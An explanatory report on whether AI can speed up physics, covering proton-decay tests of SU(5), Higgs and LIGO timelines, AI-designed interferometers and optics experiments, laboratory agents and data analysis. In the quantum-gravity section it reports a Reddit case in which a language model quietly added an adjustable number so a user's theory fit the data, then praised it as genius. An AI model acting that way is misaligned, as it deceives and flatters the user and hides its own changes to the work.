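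One set contains the down antiquark in its three colours, the electron and the neutrino. In SU(5) the electric charges of a set must add up to zero. If the antiquark has charge q, then

3q − 1 + 0 = 0,

so q = 1/3. The down quark therefore has charge −1/3, and the up quark, whose charge is greater by 1, has 2/3. A proton consists of two up quarks and a down quark, which gives it a charge of exactly 1. SU(5) thus explained in one line why the proton and the electron cancel each other so precisely that atoms are neutral.

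The theory also required 12 new particles that carry forces, besides the 12 in the Standard Model. The new ones could turn quarks into positrons, the antiparticles of electrons, so a proton would occasionally fall apart. Its average lifetime would be roughly

τ ≈ ħM⁴/(α²m⁵),

where M and m are the masses of the new particles and the proton, expressed as energies, and α is the strength of the unified force. Theorists could estimate M because the strengths of the three forces change with energy and seemed to meet near 10¹⁵ GeV. (The mass of a proton is about 0.94 GeV.) With M = 5 × 10¹⁴ GeV and α = 1/42, the formula gives 3 × 10³⁰ years. Doubling M makes the lifetime 16 times longer, so the estimates for the simplest form of the theory varied widely, from about 10²⁹ to 10³¹ years.

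Experimenters can test a lifetime that long by watching a huge number of protons for a few months. In a salt mine in Ohio, the IMB collaboration surrounded a tank of water with light sensors to detect the flash from a decay. The 3,300 tonnes of water used in the search contained about 1.1 × 10³³ protons. Even with a lifetime of 10³¹ years, about 24 of those protons should have decayed in 80 days. In 1983 the team reported seeing no decays into a positron and a pion, the kind that SU(5) favoured, and concluded that the lifetime for such decays was at least 6.5 × 10³¹ years. By 2020 the larger Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan had raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years.

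These results ruled out the simplest form of SU(5), although its mathematics was consistent. Measurements at CERN around 1990 also counted against it, because they showed that the strengths of the three forces do not quite meet at one energy. More elaborate unified theories, which predict heavier new particles and longer proton lifetimes, have not been ruled out.

### Forty-eight years for one particle

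The Higgs field, proposed in 1964, implied a new particle, the Higgs boson, but the proposal did not predict its mass. Experimenters therefore had to search a wide range of energies, and they needed new machines to reach the higher ones. CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1994, and the machine began high-energy collisions in 2010. In 2012, its experimenters announced a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV.

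Confirming gravitational waves took even longer, from Einstein's prediction in 1916 to their detection in 2015. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, more than 20 years passed between the start of LIGO's construction and its first detection, including a four-year shutdown to improve the detectors.

Only part of this time was spent on building. John Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos published the first detailed study of how experimenters might recognise a Higgs boson only in 1976, and they did not want to encourage big searches for it. An AI could have done their calculations in hours, but people would still have had to dig a 27-kilometre tunnel for the collider.

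### Why no collider can reach quantum gravity

The strength of gravity between two colliding particles, each with energy E, is about

GE²/(ħc⁵).

Physicists can ignore gravity in a collision when its dimensionless strength is tiny. This strength reaches 1 at the Planck energy, √(ħc⁵/G), which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. Quantum effects of gravity should be large near that energy. The LHC collides protons at 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV, so the Planck energy is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times higher. At the LHC's energy, the strength of gravity is about 10⁻³⁰.

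With magnets like the LHC's, a collider ring's radius must grow in proportion to its energy. A ring that reached the Planck energy would have a radius of about 400 light-years by this report's calculation, consistent with Huxiu's figure of "hundreds of light-years". In some theories with extra dimensions of space, quantum gravity would have effects that the LHC could detect. LHC experimenters looked for the tiny black holes that such theories allow and found none.

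According to Huxiu, Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that nobody can give a physicist a Lean certificate that a given theory of quantum gravity is the right one. String theory, the most popular candidate, allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them.

Weak theories accumulate when no one tests them. Huxiu cites a German physicist's count that the number of unified field theory papers on Zenodo, an open repository, has increased more than 300-fold in two years. It also describes a Reddit user who asked a language model to check his ideas and found that the model kept quietly adding an adjustable number. The number made his theory fit the data suspiciously well, and the model then called the theory a work of genius.

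### Tests that need no larger collider

The energy gap does not make quantum gravity untestable. SU(5) describes physics at energies some 70 billion times higher than the LHC's, yet an experiment using a tank of water in a mine ruled out its simplest form. The tank held so many protons that the experiment could detect proton decay even if it was extremely rare.

Another method is to let a tiny effect build up over a long distance. In some proposals, space has a grainy structure that slows high-energy light by a fraction of about E/E_P, where E is the photon's energy and E_P is the Planck energy. For a photon of 31 GeV, the fraction is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. In 2009, NASA's Fermi telescope detected such a photon from a gamma-ray burst more than seven billion light-years away. Over that distance, the predicted delay is about one second, allowing for the expansion of the universe. The photon arrived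 0.86 seconds after the start of the burst, too early for a delay of that size. Later bursts have given stricter limits. However, many theories of quantum gravity predict no such delay, so this test could not have ruled them out.

A third proposal needs neither high energies nor long distances. In 2017 two groups suggested putting two tiny masses side by side, each in a quantum superposition of two places. If the masses became entangled through gravity alone, gravity could not be an ordinary classical force. The size of the effect depends on the angle

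φ ≈ Gm²t/(ħd),

where m is each mass, d the distance between them and t the time they spend in superposition. For masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms that are 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds, φ is about 0.8, which is large enough to measure. But physicists have so far managed to send only objects millions of times lighter along two paths at once, and stray molecules or other electric and magnetic forces could easily spoil the experiment.

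Indirect tests have eliminated some theories, but Huxiu is right that they have yielded little so far, if it means positive evidence for quantum gravity. Physicists need more such tests and better instruments, and AI might help with both.

### A gravitational-wave detector found by search

The best-documented attempt to design an instrument with AI concerns LIGO. In each detector, a laser beam splits and travels down two four-kilometre arms, and mirrors send the light back. A passing gravitational wave slightly changes the length of one arm relative to the other.

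Rana Adhikari of Caltech, who had led the work on optimising the detectors in the mid-2000s, wanted to know whether a different layout would be more sensitive. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) describe how they searched for one with Urania, which is an optimisation program, not a language model.

The difficulty is the number of layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters fit together in more than 100 million ways, each with its own best values for settings such as the reflectivity of the mirrors and the distances between them. Krenn and his colleagues avoided trying each layout separately by starting with a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can change the layout just by changing the values of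 the settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings.

The physicists supplied three things:

- **The grid:** its lasers, mirrors, beam splitters and light detectors, all with adjustable numbers.
- **The limits:** for example, no light path longer than 4 kilometres, no mirror heavier than 200 kilograms and no excessive laser power on any part.
- **The goal:** the least possible noise relative to the signal, in a chosen band of frequencies.

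An existing simulator, Finesse, calculated the noise and the signal at 100 frequencies in the band. When the team used fewer frequencies, the program found useless designs that worked only at those frequencies.

Urania began with thousands of grids, most of them random, and ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel. Each optimisation adjusted the numbers in small steps that improved the result. The program kept the better designs and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on a single processor.

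For a fair comparison, the team also optimised the numbers in Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design. A design could therefore beat Voyager only by having a better layout. About 50 designs did (the preprint gives both 50 and 59). The best results were:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
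| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

These are the largest gains within each band, and the averages can be much lower. For supernovae, the average gain was 1.6. A detector that is 1.6 times as sensitive can detect events 1.6 times as far away, so it covers about four times the volume of space and should detect roughly four times as many events. For the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the average gain was 4.1, which would mean nearly 70 times as many detections.

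Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were a mess and that the program "had no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". His team took months to work out what one of them did. It sent the light through an extra three-kilometre cavity before the detector, and the reason has to do with quantum noise. Random changes a in the brightness of the light push the mirrors, which adds an error to the signal h. The light that leaves the arms carries

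h + p − Ka

in its phase, where p is the phase's own random noise and K is the strength of the push. The brightness still carries a, so a detector that reads the phase plus K times the brightness measures h + p, and the error from the push cancels. K changes with frequency, and the long cavity adjusts for this. Russian physicists had worked out the principle decades earlier, but according to Adhikari nobody had pursued it experimentally.

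Nobody has built any of the designs. The computed gains include quantum noise and laser noise but leave out the thermal motion of the mirror coatings. In the simplified designs with very short cavities, that motion was unacceptably large, so the team had to optimise them again with longer cavities. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Adhikari estimates a smaller gain for the existing LIGO, which he thinks would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if the idea had been available during construction.

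A new detector will not be built soon in any case. Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* that physicists were still discussing the design and location of the next generation in July 2026. They propose using machine learning to choose the length and orientation of the arms as well, and have tried this on a network of fictional detectors.

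### A design that physicists built

Smaller experiments can go from a computer to a laboratory much faster. Mario Krenn, the LIGO preprint's first author, started in 2014 with a program that combined lenses, crystals and other parts from his laboratory at random and stored useful combinations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how he gave it two crystals, expecting each to produce one pair of photons. The program found an arrangement that did not follow this pattern. By studying it, Krenn and his colleagues found a new way to produce entanglement, in which the paths of photons from different crystals overlap so that it is impossible to tell which crystal they came from. They also noticed a connection to graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines.

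Krenn's group used graphs in a later program, PyTheus. One of its tasks was to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Anton Zeilinger and others had proposed a way to do this in 1993, starting with two entangled pairs and measuring one photon from each. PyTheus started from a graph that covered all possible experiments of a certain size and adjusted it until the calculated output matched the desired state. The result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024, Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University reported that they had built the design and that it worked.

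This is the clearest case of an AI-designed physics experiment that measurement has confirmed. The program contributed the layout, which was simpler than the human one and used an idea from another area of optics. People chose the task, checked the design and built the apparatus. The outcome agreed with quantum mechanics, as expected after the analysis, so the experiment confirmed a new method but did not change the theory.

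This kind of search can use only the physics already in its simulator. Krenn and colleagues say the method needs a reliable simulator, a huge number of possible designs and a clearly defined goal. If real mirrors behaved in a way that no known theory describes, Urania could not exploit it.

More recent systems use language models. *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (University of Tübingen, 2026) describes one that writes computer code to produce designs, so that physicists can see the idea behind them. Physics World points out that the system does not check its own results, so people have to verify that a design produces the intended state. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to particle detectors and tests them in simulations. On historical experiments, it identified directions similar to physicists'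 existing priorities for upgrades. This is encouraging, though the language model may have been trained on text about those upgrades.

### Agents that run experiments

Some AI agents now control real equipment. In 2025 Shuxiang Cao and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, described agents that calibrated a quantum computer's chip for hours and produced entangled states on it. At Yale, Logan Wright's team studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, and people can send it suggestions from a phone. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Claude can do a week's worth of human work in one night.

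A program can run the equipment all night, every night, and change the pulses faster than a person could, but the atom takes just as long to respond to each pulse. An agent would save much less time in an experiment that already runs day and night, as the LHC does for months at a time.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) provides the most varied record, covering agents' work on six tasks from the team's own laboratory at the University of Maryland. In one, an agent took an uncalibrated spectrometer based on a diamond sensor and set it up to measure frequencies to about 1 hertz. In another, the agent had images too blurred to show directly which way each of 2,178 tiny magnets pointed, and it worked out the directions from them. Each magnet can point in two directions, so there are 2²¹⁷⁸, or about 10⁶⁵⁵, possible patterns.

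Other results from Maryland are still only designs. An agent found a sequence of control pulses that performed more than ten times better than published sequences, but only in simulation. It also designed a microwave component that is ready to be made. The evidence for a new model of a defect in boron nitride is stronger, because the model explains experimental data better than published models do. All six projects helped the group's research, but none changed a fundamental theory, which was not the group's aim.

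The agents worked in loops. An agent proposed a solution, a program scored it by a rule the agent could not change, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. This resembles the use of Lean in mathematics, but Reed and colleagues explain why the resemblance is limited. Models of physical systems contain approximations, and someone has to check by measurement whether they are good enough. Data also contain noise and errors peculiar to one apparatus, which an agent may know nothing about. The team therefore requires an agent to get a person's approval before doing anything potentially harmful or irreversible.

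Companies hope to use similar loops to discover materials. *AI could help invent new materials* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes start-ups, such as Periodic Labs, that connect AI models to increasingly automated laboratories. The start-ups must first work out how to make the substances the models propose.

### Searching data that already exist

AI does not always need a new experiment. Physicists have used neural networks and similar methods on large sets of data for decades, and those methods contributed to the study of the Higgs boson. In a 2018 review in *Nature*, Alexander Radovic and colleagues estimated their value for one search, in which the CMS experiment at the LHC looked for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. Machine learning raised the expected significance of the signal from 2.2 to 2.7 standard deviations. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the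 improvement was worth

(2.7/2.2)² ≈ 1.5

times as many collisions. CMS would have had to run the collider for half as long again to get the same improvement without it.

A discovery from 2023 depended on AI even more. Scientists at IceCube, a neutrino detector that occupies a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice, used neural networks to re-examine ten years of recordings and found neutrinos from the Milky Way. The new analysis kept more than 20 times as many useful events as the earlier one. The signal reached 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 300,000 tries. The discovery needed no new detector, but the physicists knew what to look for because maps of gamma rays had already shown where such neutrinos were likely to come from.

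Other researchers have used AI to look for patterns they did not specify in advance. Rose Yu of the University of California, San Diego, and her colleagues trained models on LHC data, and the models found the symmetries of special relativity, which physicists had known for more than a century. Kyle Cranmer's group obtained a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter that fitted the data better than the one people had devised. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that the formula lacked "the story about how you get there", and nobody has yet built a theory on it.

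A wide search also produces false alarms. Chance alone produces an excess of three standard deviations about once in 740 tries, so an AI that checks 10,000 independent patterns will find, on average, 13 or 14 in data that contain nothing new. Physicists normally require five standard deviations, or about one chance in 3.5 million, and they want to see the effect again in new data. An AI may find a promising pattern in an afternoon, but confirming it at a collider may take years.

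Old data also contain only what somebody chose to keep. Bunches of protons cross at the LHC up to 40 million times a second, but the experiments can store only a few thousand of those crossings. Since 2024, the CMS experiment has used a neural network to help select unusual crossings before they are lost. CERN now plans a much larger model that could be as big and flexible as a language model but would learn from physical data. Duncombe (2026) quotes a description of the project as "high-risk, high-gain" in *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*.

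### How much of the wait AI could remove

Huxiu argues that AI cannot speed up the physical processes that test a theory. This is true of some experiments. The sensitivity of a search for proton decay depends on the number of protons multiplied by the time spent watching them, and AI cannot make a proton decay sooner. Suppose that a large experiment takes 20 years, with 5 for theory, design and analysis and 15 for building the machine and collecting data. If AI made the theory, design and analysis 100 times faster, the project would still take a little over 15 years.

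But AI can also shorten the 15 years. If LIGO had been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive, it would have covered 33 to 52 per cent more space, by the same cubic rule as for supernovae, and detected as many events in 24 to 27 months as in a three-year observing run. CMS found that better analysis has a similar effect.

The choice of test could matter even more. The eclipse of 1919 was a good test because Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted that the sun would bend starlight by different amounts. If there are 64 rival theories and one is right, testing them one at a time might take 63 experiments. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining theories, six are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. When each experiment takes years, quickly working out where the predictions of all 64 theories differ will save a great deal of time. This work is largely calculation, which agents already do well.

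Experiments can decide between theories only if the theories disagree about something measurable. Candidates for quantum gravity mostly agree at low energies, where they all have to reproduce general relativity. An AI would have to find a measurable consequence that physicists have overlooked, and the proposal to entangle two masses through gravity suggests that some may exist. Richard Feynman discussed a related thought experiment in 1957, but the detailed proposals came 60 years later, even though they used no new laws of physics. For most of that time, physicists lacked the technology to do the experiment, but they also had not thought of it in that form.

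The slowest step differs between fields. In Wright's laboratory an agent can try an idea overnight, and AI may well speed up discoveries about atoms and materials. In particle physics and cosmology it can improve the instruments and get more from each year of data, but researchers will still wait years for the next machine. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in its journal, similarly distinguishes fields where AI already helps to steer some experiments in real time from those where its role remains speculative, and warns against treating it as a "universal solvent". Sky News Arabia is equally cautious about major discoveries.

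Despite Carena's argument about nature, her own institute, Perimeter, announced an AI initiative in October 2026. *The New York Times* describes its two aims as speeding up physics research with AI and using physics to understand how neural networks learn. Perimeter's case for the second aim, set out in the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *The next phase of AI will need to draw on deep science*, is that physicists are used to finding simple structure beneath apparent complexity and could help make AI systems easier to understand. More understandable systems could also help experimenters, who need to know why a network has picked one collision out of millions. Perimeter does only theory, so its physicists will depend on other people's telescopes and detectors to test the ideas they and their agents produce.
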